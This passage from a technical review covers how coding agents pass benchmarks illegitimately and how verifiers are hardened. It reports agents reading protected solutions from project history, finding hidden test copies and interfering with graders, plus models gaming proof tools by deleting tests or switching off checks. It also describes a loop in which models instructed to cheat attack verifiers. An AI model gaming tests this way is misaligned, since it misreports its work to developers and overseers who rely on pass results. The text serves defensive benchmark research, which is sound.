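When a wrong program passes, the right way to fix the check depends on why the program passed. If the tests check too little, the developer needs better tests. If the agent copied an answer or interfered with the grader, more tests of the same kind may not help.

Luo and colleagues therefore sort passes into three groups: legitimate, unearned, and unearned through gaming. The last label requires the evidence of deliberate, grade-related cheating described earlier. Automatic rules first flag suspicious actions, such as reading a project's history. A language model then judges the whole run. A second model challenges that judgment by looking for gaming in a pass judged legitimate, or by checking whether the evidence supports the verdict when a pass was judged unearned. If the two disagree, another model decides. This changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases.

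The method showed that different models expose different faults in the same benchmark. These are the results for OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | Tasks passed | Passed by gaming | Unearned for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 |

A developer who saw only GPT-5.1 Codex's results would strengthen the tests, while one who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's would block access to the solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol may have exposed fewer weak tests because it so often copied the official fix, which usually works.

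Gaming rates rose and fell similarly across Anthropic's models. Luo and colleagues found gaming in 24% of the tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also passed fewer tasks, but this explains little of the drop, because Fable 5 had gamed two-thirds of the tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Differences in setup might explain more, since the runs did not all have the same access to the internet and project histories. The figures therefore do not measure a model's honesty.

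The team repaired three tasks, and one repair shows why rerunning a known exploit is a poor final test. An agent had read a protected solution in the project's history. A patch stopped the same commands from working, but one of seven new attempts read a copy of the hidden test stored elsewhere in the environment. After the team removed that copy, no further attempt reached protected material, and one agent passed legitimately. With so few attempts, this is only weak evidence that agents can't reach protected material another way.

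### A loop of attack and repair

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for weaknesses. To measure how common the weaknesses are, the researchers first instructed three models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the verifiers' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%.

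The researchers then built a system to repair verifiers. It begins by moving the verifier to a separate environment and copying over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. After that, it repeats the following steps up to 15 times:

1. An attacking model reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
2. A judge confirms that a successful attempt really was a cheat.
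3. A repairing model changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of files to copy.
4. The system checks that honest work still passes. If it does, the repaired version becomes the next target. If not, the repairing model tries again.

Step 4 tests each repair in three ways. A reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken the checks or change what the task requires. The system then runs a stored set of known honest solutions, all of which must still pass. Finally, a model that has seen neither the verifier nor a solution attempts the task from scratch. This last test caught a faulty repair that all 11 stored solutions had passed, because the repair no longer copied a file that a new, equally valid solution needed.

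The experiment tested whether a weaker model could protect a verifier against stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired the verifiers for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and three stronger models then attacked them. The table shows the success rate of one of the attackers, Claude Opus 5.

| Verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks with published methods | Attacks with the verifier's code visible |
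|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| In a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The separate environment stopped most of the published attacks, and the repairs removed many others with little harm to honest work. But an attacker that could read the verifier's code still succeeded 63% of the time. This matters because an agent in training may learn how its verifier behaves without seeing the code. The attack rate in the last column was still falling when the loop ended, though more slowly than at first, from 67.0% after ten rounds to 63.1% after 15.

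Repeated search worked better than a single large repair. When the system collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and made one repair with the same checks on honest work, the last figure was 83.3%. A repaired verifier seems to have new weaknesses that nobody can find until the repair is made.

The checks on honest solutions were essential. Removing them lowered the attack rate slightly further, to 57.5%, which would have looked like an improvement to a team that measured only attacks. But honest attempts then passed only 71.2% of the time.

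All these attackers had instructions to cheat, so the rates measure how easily a capable agent could cheat, and ordinary agents would cheat less. Across all the benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 could initially cheat on 295 tasks without help. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them, but some of those may still be open to cheating, because an attack that works 30% of the time fails three times in a row about a third of the time. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues have not yet trained a model with repaired verifiers. The loop searches for cheats, so tests that accept an honest mistake may stay as weak as before.

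### Proofs of the wrong thing

Formal verification can rule out errors on untested inputs, but only if the specification matches what people want, as the "provably correct" `inc` function showed.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, studied this with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification consists of preconditions, which restrict the inputs a program may receive, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the result. The researchers removed these from 110 short programs and had language models write them again, along with the hints the verifier needs to complete a proof. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel and revising after each error message, succeeded on 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts.

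One program searches a list for a value x and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. A model wrote postconditions equivalent to these:

```dafny
ensures index == -1 ==> x !in a[..]
ensures index >= 0 ==> index < a.Length && a[index] == x
```

Under the first line, a result of −1 means x is not in the list. Under the second, a result of zero or more means x is at that position. Dafny confirmed that the program satisfies both. A program that always returns −2 would also satisfy both, because neither line covers that result.

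The tests exposed the gap because Dafny can check them using only the specification, not the program's code. One test searches for 2 in the list [3, 2, 1, 3] and expects position 1. Dafny could not prove this because the specification also allowed −2. Adding a line that requires the result to be at least −1 solved the problem.

Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, leaving out syntax errors and timeouts. In seven, Dafny verified the program's code, but the tests failed because a postcondition was too weak or missing. Without the tests, Dafny would have accepted all seven. Weak specifications were uncommon in this experiment, but the programs were short and each came with carefully written tests.

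A specification can also be too strict. One version required the search to return the first position of x, although the description allows any, so it would reject correct programs. To catch this, the researchers wrote statements that Dafny should fail to prove, such as the claim that a search for 3 in the same list always returns position 0. They found four specifications that either were too strict about the result or allowed inputs the description excludes, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four.

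Mutation testing works on specifications too. For each input, *VeriContest* (2026) collects wrong outputs, some from programs with planted bugs, and checks that the postconditions reject them. A specification that accepts −2 for the search above would fail this test.

Models can also game a proof tool. Faria and colleagues had to instruct the models not to insert unproved assumptions, switch off the check that a program finishes, or delete tests. They still recommend that a person inspect the result. That person therefore reads the specification instead of the program, which saves work only if the specification is easier to understand.

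Language models may struggle to write correct specifications for large systems. Engineers use the specification language TLA+ to describe systems in which many things happen at once, such as databases spread over several computers. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* that a TLA+ specification can be well formed and still describe the wrong behavior, for example because one condition is too weak. With the best instructions they tried, only 8.6% of the specifications that models wrote passed an automatic check of the system's possible states. Most of those models were small or old, so the Dafny results are probably a better guide to current ability on short programs.

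### Fixed specifications and changing checks

Luo and colleagues argue that developers must keep maintaining their benchmarks, because agents may now be able to exploit weaknesses that none could exploit last year. The Qwen Team's experience supports this, since it had to add patterns to its monitor as agents found new tricks. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues suggest running their repair loop during training so that the verifier improves with the model.

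The argument for a fixed verifier is that a strong specification remains valid however long it is used. Whether a list is sorted doesn't depend on who wrote the program that produced it. Multi-step SWE relies on this by taking both its instructions and its tests from existing standards, release notes and reference programs. Its tests change when a new version of Lua handles numbers differently, but only because Lua's developers changed the language.

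These two views are largely compatible, because a team can change how it enforces a specification without changing the specification itself. The repair loop changes only the verifier and the agent's environment, never the task's instructions. AI models have found bugs in Lean's checkers, which shows that proof checkers need this kind of maintenance too.

Nobody can write a complete specification for some goals, such as an attractive web page or code that maintainers would want to merge. The verifier is then a proxy, and if it stays fixed, it may become less reliable as generators improve. But changing it means that earlier and later scores can't be compared and that the team has to measure its precision again, and a careless change can make it reject honest work. Teams can reduce these problems by moving as much of the check as possible into fixed tests. For example, a test can check whether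 a web form sends the right data, so that a model or a person has to judge only how the page looks.
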